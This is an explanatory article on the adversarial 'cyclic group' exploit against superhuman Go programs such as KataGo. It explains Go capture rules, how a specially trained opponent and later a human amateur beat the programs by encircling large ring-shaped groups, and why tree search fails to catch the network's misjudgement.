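# The cyclic group weakness in superhuman Go programs and what it shows about learned concepts

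## The rules of capture, the program KataGo and the ring-shaped group

The cyclic group weakness is a flaw in the strongest computer programs for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones and compete to control more of the board. Most of the research on it concerns KataGo, a free, open-source program that plays far better than any human. In 2022 a team of researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that this opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays at the level of a human novice. It wins by one manoeuvre. KataGo builds a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, the opponent surrounds the loop, and KataGo plays elsewhere until the opponent captures the whole loop and removes it from the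 board.

The loss is strange because KataGo could easily prevent it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, the team's Go expert judged that somebody who had played for a few months or less might find a move that saves the group. A reader needs only a small part of the rules of Go to see why, and to see what the program gets wrong.

### Groups, liberties and capture

Players place stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in the full game, and never move them afterwards. At the end, each side scores one point for every intersection its stones occupy or surround. White moves second and receives a few extra points in compensation.

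In an early draft of KataGo's rules, two points are adjacent if they touch horizontally or vertically, but not diagonally. Stones of one colour connected through adjacent points form a group, and an empty point adjacent to any of its stones is a liberty of that group. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with exactly one liberty is in atari, so the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move.

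For example, three black stones on C3, C4 and D4 (letters mark columns and numbers mark rows) form a bent line. With no other stones nearby, the group has seven liberties: C2, B3, D3, B4, E4, C5 and D5. If White has stones on C2, B3, B4, C5 and D5, only D3 and E4 remain. The middle stone, on C4, then has no empty point beside it, but it stays on the board because it shares the group's two remaining liberties. If White plays E4, the group is in atari. Black can then extend to D3, which gives the group two new liberties, D2 and E3. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays D3 and captures all three stones.

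Liberties are therefore a property of the whole group, and adding up the empty neighbours of each stone gives the wrong answer. Before White's stones arrived, C3 had three empty neighbours, C4 had two and D4 had three, which makes eight. The right number is seven, because D3 touches both C3 and D4. In symbols, the liberties of a group G are the set of empty points adjacent to at least one stone in G, and the liberty count is the size of that set. A short procedure finds it exactly:

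1. Put any one stone of the group on a list of stones to visit.
2. Take a stone off the list, mark it as visited and look at its neighbours. Add each empty neighbour to a set of liberties, unless the set already contains it. Add each neighbour of the same colour to the list, unless it is already there or already has a mark.
3. Repeat the second step until the list is empty, then count the set.

The procedure keeps a set of liberties so that it counts a shared point such as D3 only once, and it marks stones so that it processes each one only once. A beginner does much the same with a finger on the board, and an ordinary computer program does it in a tiny fraction of a second.

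### Eyes, ko and races

An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. The smallest eye is a single point. An opponent's stone played there has no liberties, so it can survive only by capturing something. In an example from University of Alberta course notes, White fills a point on a tiny board, but the black stones around it still have liberties elsewhere, so the white stones are removed instead. Many versions of the rules forbid this kind of suicide.

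One eye therefore only delays capture, since the opponent can fill all the outside liberties first and the eye last. Two separate eyes prevent capture because the opponent could fill either one only after filling the other. Under the rules KataGo follows, a group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn. Most groups in the middle of a game are not yet pass-alive, and much of the skill in Go lies in judging which of them will become so.

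The ko rule prevents endless repetition. Sometimes, after a player captures one stone, the opponent could immediately capture the capturing stone and restore the earlier position. The beginner's guide *Rules of Weiqi* (weiqi is the Chinese name for Go) states the rule as a ban on any move that recreates a previous position. Before retaking, the opponent must play somewhere else, usually making a threat large enough that the first player has to answer it.

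When two opposing groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they race. Each side fills the other's liberties, and the group that runs out first is captured. In the simplest case, with no eyes and no shared liberties, a group with m liberties beats one with n if its owner moves first and m is at least n, or if the opponent moves first and m is larger than n. Miscounting by one liberty can therefore make a player misjudge who will win, and a player who believes that a group has fifteen liberties when it has five will see no reason to join the race.

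In real races, the attacker may need a preparatory move before playing on some liberty, because a stone placed there immediately could itself be captured. A group's number of fighting liberties is the number of moves the attacker would actually need to capture it, which can differ from the number of empty points next to the group.

### The ring

Most groups in Go are lines, clumps or branching shapes. In a line or a tree of stones, only one route connects any two stones. The stones of a cyclic group form a large closed ring around other stones. Wang and colleagues describe it as a group "with a cycle instead of tree structure". The weakness depends on the size of the loop and the presence of stones inside it, so this phrase is too broad if taken literally. It would include four stones in a tight square, which already have two routes from corner to corner.

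A black ring along the border of a six-by-six square has 20 stones and encloses 16 points. If White has a two-by-two block in the centre and has filled all 24 of the ring's outside liberties, Black has 12 liberties left, because the 12 empty points between the ring and the block all touch the ring. Adding up the liberties of each stone separately gives 16, because each of the four inner corner points touches two black stones and is counted twice. The exact procedure handles the ring as easily as the bent line. It moves from one stone in both directions and stops when the two paths meet on the far side, where the stones are already marked.

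On a line or a tree, the marks are unnecessary, because a walk that follows a simpler rule, never stepping straight back to the previous stone, would also visit every stone once and then stop. On a ring, that walk would never end. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network's learned way of counting has no equivalent of the marks and so counts the same liberties repeatedly.

Small rings are common in Go. Eight black stones around one empty point form a closed loop whose interior is an eye, which makes the group safer. A large ring has a similar outline, but any white stones inside it take up space, reduce its liberties and may keep Black from making eyes there. If Black captures them, as a beginner would, their points become empty and the ring gains liberties and room for eyes. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that a human facing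 these attacks could simply capture the inside stones before the ring falls, because those stones have few liberties and White cannot defend them.

The rings vary in size and shape. Tseng and colleagues trained several opponents against different versions of KataGo and mapped where the captured rings lay. One opponent produced mostly six-by-six squares like the example above, another produced a much larger, oblong ring, and a third tended to produce a nearly minimal one around a small diamond of stones. These differences hardly matter to a human, since a player who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. Such rings can occur in normal play but, according to Wang and colleagues, are very uncommon, which is directly relevant to how KataGo learned the game.

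### How KataGo works

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that uses the network to look ahead. Its general design comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

The network is convolutional. It represents the board as a stack of channels, each a board-sized grid of numbers, and passes the stack through many layers. In a typical layer, each new number at a point depends only on the old numbers at that point and the eight around it, so information about a distant stone has to travel across the board layer by layer. KataGo adds one shortcut, called global pooling. At a few places, the network computes the average and the maximum of some channels over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point, without the locations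 they came from.

KataGo's network receives the stones, the recent moves and some facts that ordinary code computes beforehand. These facts include three maps that mark the stones of groups with exactly one, two or three liberties, so the network never has to learn to recognise atari. It receives no count for groups with four or more liberties and has to compute any information it uses about that number from the stones.

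Several outputs, or heads, sit on top of the layers:

- The policy head gives each possible next move a probability.
- The value head estimates the chance of winning.
- The ownership head predicts, for each point, which player will hold it at the end of the game.

The network also predicts the score. Wang and colleagues note that the ownership predictions play no part in choosing moves. Wu added them to speed up training, because errors in the ownership map show which parts of the board the network evaluated incorrectly, which a loss alone does not. The ownership predictions are also useful for studying the program, since they show whether the network predicts that a particular group will live.

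Before each move, KataGo grows a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at each step choosing the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after c, P(c) is the probability from the policy head, N(c) is the number of earlier walks through c, and N is the total for all the moves available at that step. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages for the moves that led to it. Each position examined this way counts as one visit, and the program generally plays the move with the most visits. The search uses a true result only where a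 line of play reaches the end of the game, and depends on the value head everywhere else.

KataGo's training needs no human games. The program began with random moves and played against itself. From the records of these games, the policy head learned to imitate the outcome of the search, and the value head learned to predict the winner. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The resulting network won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had beaten top professionals. Volunteers later continued the training on their own machines. The network targeted by the 2022 attack had 40 blocks with 256 channels each and had been trained on about 57 million self-play games. Wang and colleagues estimated that this training would take a single V100 processor at least 15,881 days. Tseng and colleagues raised the estimate to 21,681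 days to account for the deeper searches in later games.

Nearly all of that experience consists of positions that two copies of the same strong player would reach. If neither copy tends to build or attack large rings, the value head gets little correction on positions with such rings.

The networks in the main attacks were all convolutional, but KataGo's newest design, released by August 2026, is based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, told its customers about the release in the notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*.

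### What "superhuman" means

KataGo's strength depends on the network and the number of visits, so a claim that the program is superhuman should specify both. Researchers express strength in Elo points, where a lead of 400 means roughly ten wins for every loss. The best human was rated 3845 when Wang and colleagues made their estimates, and the highest human rating on record was 3877 in May 2024. Wang and colleagues call the 2022 KataGo network in the table Latest, and Tseng and colleagues call it base-victim.

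| Network | Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | 1 (no search) | 2738 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 KataGo network | 8 | 3063 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 KataGo network | 512 | 4500 | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 KataGo network | 64 | 3951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 KataGo network | 64 | 3967 | Tseng and colleagues |

Without any search, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional. With 8 visits it would rank among the top 500 humans, and with more than 128 it surpasses the best human players. The two later networks, which had also trained on ring positions, surpass them at about 64 visits.

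These numbers are extrapolations, because no human has played enough games against KataGo to fix its rating directly. Wang and colleagues instead used a chain of comparisons. ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best human nine times in ten, which gives it a rating of at least 4245, and added 150 points for its later version. They treated the network from Wu's paper as equal to that later version, then subtracted 834 points for reducing the network's search to 1600 visits. The 2022 network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3200 games against this reduced version, so they subtracted another 823 points, which gave the 2022 network a rating of 2738.

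A mistake of a hundred points somewhere in the chain would not matter much, because the program is so far above human level at a few hundred visits. But the chain assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This works well among ordinary Go players, but it fails for the opponent that Wang and colleagues trained, which beats KataGo and loses to amateurs.

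## How a specially trained opponent found the weakness

The project began with a position that no real game would produce. Michael Dennis arranged black stones in separate columns beside a large white group. Black can always win from there by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any columns that are still separate. Once all the columns are connected, they surround the white group and Black can capture it. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because the task is long and a single missed connection loses the game.

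A real game against KataGo would almost never reach such a board, so the failure is weak evidence about its strength. The team then looked for an opponent that starts from an empty board, plays only legal moves and still leads KataGo into a losing mistake.

The team had reasons to doubt that they would find an exploit. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that, in a game like Go, no opponent can exploit. KataGo's actual training has no such guarantee, but it might have come close to that equilibrium. Even if an exploit existed, finding it could have taken as much computing power as training KataGo. The team therefore tracked the computing power they used as well as the win rate. Otherwise they could have "beaten" KataGo by training a copy of it for longer, which would show only that KataGo is not yet perfect. They wanted an opponent that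 beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, because that pattern points to a specific weakness.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by having it play every game against a fixed KataGo network, a method they call victim-play. In self-play both sides learn, but here the victim never changes, so a trick that works once will probably work again, and the adversary can refine it. The adversary learns only from its own turns. If it also learned from KataGo's turns, its policy head would come to imitate KataGo's play rather than exploit it.

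The team could show KataGo's network any position and read its outputs, but did not allow themselves to inspect its weights, the numbers it had learned. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has that much access.

They used it to change how the adversary looks ahead. KataGo's ordinary search uses its own policy head to guess the opponent's replies, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search works like this:

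1. At a position where the adversary is to move, it chooses a move to explore by KataGo's usual formula, using its own network.
2. At a position where KataGo would be to move, it queries KataGo's network and draws a reply at random, according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy head.
3. When it averages its evaluations, it counts only finished games and positions where the adversary is to move.

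The second step makes a trap attractive if KataGo will probably answer it badly, even when the move is unsound. Suppose the adversary has a 95% chance of winning if KataGo ignores a trap and a 5% chance if KataGo defends. An ordinary search would assume KataGo defends, since that is the best reply, and value the trap at about 5%. If KataGo's policy head gives the defence only a 30% probability, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5%, or 68%.

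This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. The team also wrote a recursive version, which runs a full KataGo search at every position where KataGo would be to move. That multiplies the compute by the victim's number of visits, so they used it mainly to check how much worse the simpler version performed. Against victims with up to 128 visits, the final adversary did not perform measurably worse with the simpler version.

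The adversary's network was small, with 6 blocks of 96 channels, and each evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation of one by KataGo's network. It started with random weights because the team's own rules barred them from copying KataGo's, and because they thought a random start was more likely to reveal weaknesses than to produce another strong Go player. However, a random player loses almost every game to a strong one, so it learns almost nothing from wins and losses. KataGo's extra outputs, such as the ownership map, gave the adversary a little to learn from even in lost games.

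The main remedy was a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against a weak early version and move up whenever its win rate passed a threshold. In the run where the adversary eventually found the ring, the curriculum had 28 stages. The first eleven used successive checkpoints without search, from a network as small as the adversary's own up to the 2022 KataGo network. The other 17 used the 2022 network with search, doubling the number of visits at each stage from 2 to 131,072. The threshold was 50% at first and 75% once the victim began to search.

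A DeepMind team led by Finbarr Timbers was doing similar work at the same time. Wang and colleagues report that it trained an opponent that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. The attacks worked on two programs with unrelated code, so a simple programming bug in KataGo is an unlikely explanation.

### The passing trick

The first successful adversary learned to make KataGo end the game too early, not to attack rings. It trained against six KataGo checkpoints in turn, none of which used search.

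A game of Go ends when both players pass one after the other. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning unable to escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. A program that scores games needs a fixed rule. Under the rule used here, an empty region belongs to a player only if it borders that player's stones alone, and the program removes a dead-looking stone only if its owner could not save it even with unlimited moves in a row.

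The pass-adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and places a few weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them and win by a wide margin, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Because the weak stones are still on the board, most of the empty space around them borders both colours and counts for neither player, so the adversary's corner is enough to win.

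In a sample of 250 games, the 2022 network without search passed and lost in 247. After the network's final move, its value head always estimated a win probability above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86. The best version of the pass-adversary won 1047 of 1048 games, after training with about 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

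Many Go players were unimpressed. In *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, several commenters objected that KataGo wins these games under the rules humans use. One argued that KataGo was behaving exactly as its users would want. Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors, answered that the team had used rules on which KataGo itself had trained. The network also receives the current rules as input, and the team had switched off the options that make KataGo pass more readily against people. David Wu estimated that at least a few percent of the training games, and perhaps as many as 20%, used these rules or close equivalents.

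So KataGo did make a mistake under the rules it was playing by. The critics' better argument was that a very small amount of search removes the problem. At 8 visits the pass-adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or 88% when it used recursive search, which takes more computation. At 16 visits even the recursive version won only 8%, and at 32 the trick stopped working. Hardly anybody runs KataGo with so few visits. The passing trick exposes a flaw in the network's judgement without search, but it could not show that KataGo can be beaten as people normally use it.

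### The second attack finds the ring

The team blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside pass-alive territory. They did not want later adversaries to get stuck learning the same trick, according to *Pass attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked. With the rule in place, the pass-adversary lost all 1000 of its test games. The team then trained a new adversary with the longer curriculum, and it learned to capture cyclic groups.

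The patch brought a fault of its own. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones and both sides do best to leave the area alone. A program that may not pass eventually has to play there. In a separate run, which started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint, the adversary found exactly this fault and won by setting up such standoffs. It lost to KataGo without the patch. A win against the patched program is therefore not enough to establish a weakness in KataGo, and the team also tested the cyclic-adversary against the unmodified version:

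| Version of the 2022 KataGo network | Visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passing rule | 1 (no search) | 1048 | 100% |
| Unmodified | 1 (no search) | 1000 | 100% |
| With the passing rule | 4096 | 1052 | 95.7% |
| Unmodified | 4096 | 1000 | 97.3% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these games. It did no worse against the unmodified program, so it cannot be exploiting the patch. At 4096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human, and the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. An earlier version of the paper reports a lower win rate, 77.6% against the unmodified network at 2048 visits, because the adversary it describes had less training.

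Training the final adversary used about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 processor, or 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo. Their estimate is a lower bound, so the true share is probably smaller. It would be about 10% by the later estimate from Tseng and colleagues. The adversary played only about a million training games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but games near the end of the curriculum took a lot of computation because the victim searched so deeply before each move. Much of that computation added little at ordinary settings. A checkpoint that had used 4.7% of KataGo's computing power already won 65% of its games against the patched network at 4096 visits, and one that had used 7.6% won 94%.

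This is a small fraction of the computing that went into KataGo but a lot for a hobbyist, which may be part of why nobody had found the exploit earlier. Professionals and amateurs had played against KataGo and analyzed games with it since 2019, and as far as the team knows, none had used a ring to beat it.

### From confused captures to rings

The team trained the adversary to win, without building anything about rings into the method, and learned only after the training run that Go programs had trouble with cyclic groups. To find out how the strategy developed, their Go expert looked at games from about ten points in the run, which lasted 545 million training steps. For each point, the expert reviewed five of the adversary's games against each of four victims: an early checkpoint, a middle one, and the 2022 network with and without search. The samples are small, so the timings below are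 approximate.

Early in training, the adversary won mainly against the early checkpoint. The expert found no consistent plan in these games. The victim would misjudge the liberties of some group and lose it, often when it could have saved the group a move or so earlier.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary had developed a plan and was regularly beating the middle checkpoint and the 2022 network, both without search. It gave up most of the board and let the victim build one very large group with few liberties. Around that group it set up many ko fights and left single stones in atari, where the victim could capture them at any time. The victim did not react to the shortage of liberties. Often it lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to keep two groups connected, after which the adversary captured everything. Some of these large groups were cyclic, but most were not.

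That stage makes it harder to blame the weakness on the ring alone. KataGo's input marks groups with two liberties, so the network had the information it needed and still played the losing move. Without search, the network was also unreliable about other large groups that were about to run out of liberties.

The same plan worked less well against the early checkpoint, and the adversary's win rate against it began to fall. The expert attributes this to the weaker network playing more defensive moves when it is far ahead. It captures loose stones whether or not it needs to, and some of those captures happen to save the large group, apparently without the network judging the position any better. Human beginners do something similar when they cannot tell which threats are real.

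From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mostly on rings. It kept beating the 2022 network playing without search, but struggled against the same network at 4096 visits until nearly 500 million steps. The expert suspects that its traps were too short. If KataGo's last chance to save the group comes only a move or two before the capture, a search will find the danger in time. Successful attacks on the searching victim seemed to leave at least three moves between that last chance and the capture, and towards the end of training the adversary began to build rings that left this gap.

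Leaving many stones in atari, by contrast, had won almost no games against the network at 4096 visits. The adversary therefore seems to have switched to rings because they kept the danger hidden for longer.

Tests on other board sizes also link the wins to the rings. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it builds its ring only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and those are the sizes on which it wins.

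Odd play alone does not explain the result either. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs that play strangely. One plays random moves as near the edge as it can, one fills the board in a spiral, one plays at random and one mirrors the opponent's moves. The edge program won 45% of its games as White against the unmodified network without search, but none of the programs did well once KataGo searched with 4 visits. Against the patched network, only the mirroring program won any games, and very rarely.

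### A weak player that beats a strong one

Apart from its one manoeuvre, the cyclic-adversary plays poor Go. In a game that the team's expert annotated for FAR AI's *Game analysis*, it opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% by move 9. The expert agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage by then.

Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played the cyclic-adversary twice. He won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He also beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The team then put the cyclic-adversary on KGS, a public Go server, for a month. It played over 2300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner down to 1, followed by the stronger dan ranks.

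The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games against a human because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of the human would have helped much, because the adversary does not adapt well even to other versions of KataGo. For instance, the final cyclic-adversary did well against the middle checkpoint from its curriculum but poorly against the early one.

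KataGo's losses to such a weak player mean that the word "superhuman" needs qualifying. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### A human learns the strategy

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, studied the adversary's games and then played the attack without computer help. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server at the time. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would win almost every game against any opponent. Pelrine later beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a separate open-source program,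 at 100,000 visits per move.

The adversary's victories alone do not show what kind of weakness it had found. It queries KataGo's network throughout its search, so it might have been steering towards particular arrangements of stones that make the network err, much as carefully chosen noise can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph. Or it might have memorised a line of play, an even narrower exploit that would fail as soon as KataGo answered differently. But Pelrine had no network to query and could not have predicted KataGo's replies move by move, and the nine-stone game began from a different board position. He learned a plan from the game records, which was to place a small group where the program will surround it, surround the resulting ring in turn, and make the capture certain before the program defends. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean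 and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the attack as a general strategy that people can understand.

The plan takes some skill to carry out, since the attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. But players other than Pelrine have since used it against the strong programs KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

The plan also seems to work better against other programs when a human uses it than when the adversary does. Against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits, the adversary won only 8 of 132 games, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of Leela Zero's. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4096 visits. The settings differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Pelrine could adjust to Leela Zero's actual moves.

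## How a game is lost, and why search does not save it

A complete game that Pelrine annotated for Wang and colleagues shows how slowly the attack develops. KataGo played Black with the passing rule switched on and used 1600 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. White was the cyclic-adversary after 498 million of its 545 million training steps. The game lasted 298 moves, and KataGo lost by 83.5 points.

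### From the opening to the capture

The adversary, playing White, opened poorly and was already far behind at move 20, when it began a manoeuvre that it repeats in game after game. It formed a square of four stones in one quarter of the board, where KataGo, playing Black, could enclose them. A human would call these stones dead, so a strong player would not criticise anything KataGo had done up to this point.

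Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is more likely to leave a move unanswered in an area where it is already strong.

At move 74 White began to use the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves it built a wall around Black's stones in the top left, which formed a closed ring around the white square. KataGo, playing Black, did not stop it. A human would have noticed that Black's ring had no link to its other groups and would have checked whether the ring could make two eyes, break out or capture something.

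At move 189, KataGo, playing Black, could still have saved the ring, and with it a huge win, by playing at the point marked A in the annotation. Pelrine considers such saving moves trivial for any human at KataGo's normal level. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. Black had no chance to make up the loss in the remaining 109 moves.

Forming a ring is not necessarily a mistake. In one of Pelrine's own games against KataGo at 100,000 visits, his inner group was in place by move 36, and at move 95 the best move for KataGo, playing Black, was to complete the ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 KataGo could save none of its stones in that area, and it resigned. Its error was leaving the ring undefended in the meantime. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* repeats Pelrine's remarks to the Financial Times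 that the program did not notice the danger even when the encirclement was nearly complete, and that a human would easily have spotted it.

The scores are lopsided in both directions because so much depends on one capture. If it fails, the adversary has given up most of the board and gets nothing in return. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against KataGo at 4096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

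The manoeuvre also needs space, which helps explain why the adversary wins only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger. A six-by-six ring away from the edge, together with its interior and the 24 white stones that seal it off, takes up 60 points. That is most of the 81 points on a 9-by-9 board but less than half of the 144 on a 12-by-12 board. The adversary played 4% of its training games on each of these two sizes, so lack of practice on small boards cannot be the whole explanation.

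### KataGo's forecasts in the games it loses

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicts with more than 99% confidence that it will win. Its predicted chance of winning then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues also measured the error in KataGo's forecasts over whole games. They used the binary cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the eventual winner. A forecast of 50% scores 0.69 whoever wins. A forecast of 99% scores 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the loss sharply. The team averaged the loss over games that KataGo lost at 4096 visits and compared the result with ordinary games of KataGo against itself. In the lost games, the loss stayed high for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. The forecasts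 still improved late, because the programs usually play on long after the capture.

In some games the forecast swings back and forth before settling on a loss. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports one such game, which KataGo played as White with 4096 visits. KataGo put its probability of winning at 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250, and more than 99% at move 254. The forecast was below 1% again at move 266, back at 99% at move 268, and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring at move 273, and KataGo correctly predicted a loss for the remaining 74 moves.

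The adversary's own forecasts changed much more slowly and were less confident, so the true outcome probably did not reverse five times in 24 moves. Wang and colleagues do not explain the swings, which happened during a ko fight. Each ko threat and its answer postpone the capture by two moves, which may have been enough to put it beyond the search's depth again.

Even when KataGo wins, it shows little sign of recognising the danger. Pelrine looked at ten of its wins, and in every one the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on the next turn with correct play, but let KataGo save it. This happened partly because the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, so it sometimes predicted that KataGo would not defend and that the capture could wait. In the other six, KataGo broke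 out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. Those moves may reflect an accurate judgement of the threat, but a player far ahead also makes them routinely to finish off a game.

### Why looking ahead repeats the error

Search is supposed to catch the network's mistakes. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the program plays out promising moves to check whether they lead to something good or whether the network misjudged them. This works if positions further down the tree are easier to judge than the one on the board. Positions with a doomed ring don't become easier to judge until the capture is very close. If a line stops before the capture, the value head again rates the ring as safe, and the search passes that value back up the tree.

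As an example with invented numbers, suppose that KataGo has one last chance to defend, that the policy head gives the defence a probability of 1%, and that the value head predicts a 99% chance of winning whatever Black plays. When all the values are equal, the search formula picks the move with the largest P(c) / (1 + N(c)), so the visits are divided roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. The defence gets about 16 of 1600 visits. Those visits also return 99%, because the network rates the ring as safe with or without the defence, so the search adds nothing to the policy head's first guess.

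To find out that the other moves lose, the search has to follow one of them to the capture, and that requires White to attack correctly inside the tree. KataGo uses the same network to choose White's replies. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, it will tend to give attacks on it low probabilities. Suppose White needs three particular moves and the policy head gives each of them 5%. As long as the values stay equal, about one visit in 8000 follows the whole attack. A search of 1600 visits will probably miss it, while a search of 500,000 visits will reach it about 60 times. If White needs a fourth such move, the larger search reaches the capture only about three times.

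Wu's tests suggest that the policy and value predictions both mislead the search, in other programs as well as KataGo. In comments under the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he reports checking these predictions in particular test positions for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero. All three misjudged rings as badly as KataGo does.

The search averages its evaluations, so finding the capture once has little effect on a move's value. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts this with minimax, the traditional method in chess programs, which values a position by its best continuation for the player to move. If a search has collected 1000 evaluations that give Black a 99% chance of winning after some move and ten that give 0%, the average is still 98%. Under minimax, the value would drop to zero as soon as those ten showed that White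 can force the capture. The average does eventually fall, because the search chooses White's moves to minimize Black's chances and so returns to the capture more and more often once it has found it. The formula also raises the priority of neglected moves as the total number of visits grows. With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly.

Researchers knew before the attack on KataGo that this family of search methods can miss forced losses. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) tested UCT, an earlier form of the same search, on chess. Even with a high-quality evaluation function, UCT did poorly compared with a shallow minimax search and fell into "soft traps", which are common even in games between grandmasters. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews similar findings on "shallow traps", positions in which the opponent can force a win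 in fairly few moves. It also cites a proof that, in the worst case, the time UCT needs to reach the right answer grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

In the chess experiments, the search failed although the evaluation was good. KataGo's search also has to rely on an evaluation that is confidently wrong along most of the line. A search of 32 visits is enough to defeat the passing trick, perhaps because the search receives the true result instead of another estimate once a single reply by the opponent ends the game.

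### How much more search helps

The cyclic-adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more. Its win rate against the unmodified 2022 network was 97.3% at 4096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The team played only 50 games at each of the two highest visit counts, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the decline from 97.3% is too large to be chance.

Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many visits in its matches against professionals. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the team ran 1024 search threads in parallel. For a given number of visits, running more threads in parallel tends to weaken the search, so using fewer threads might have produced somewhat better results.

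Win rates are an imperfect guide to whether search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Wang and colleagues give three other reasons why the adversary might win less often:

- Its model of KataGo, which leaves out search, becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more.
- A victim with much more search plays differently from those the adversary trained against.
- KataGo might simply form fewer rings, without judging them any better.

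The team found direct evidence for the first reason. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits. In five of those losses, it had already trapped a ring and had a certain win, then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. Pelrine returned to the last winning position in each of these five games and had the adversary choose again with a simulation of KataGo's search inside its own. It found the right move every time. Simulating 10 visits was enough in two positions, and the other three needed 100, 10,000 and 100,000. More than half of KataGo's wins at this setting therefore came from mistakes that the adversary would have avoided with a better model of its opponent.

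Giving the adversary more search without improving its model does not have the same effect. Against KataGo at 4096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. More than 600 did not help and may have hurt.

### Retesting the deciding positions

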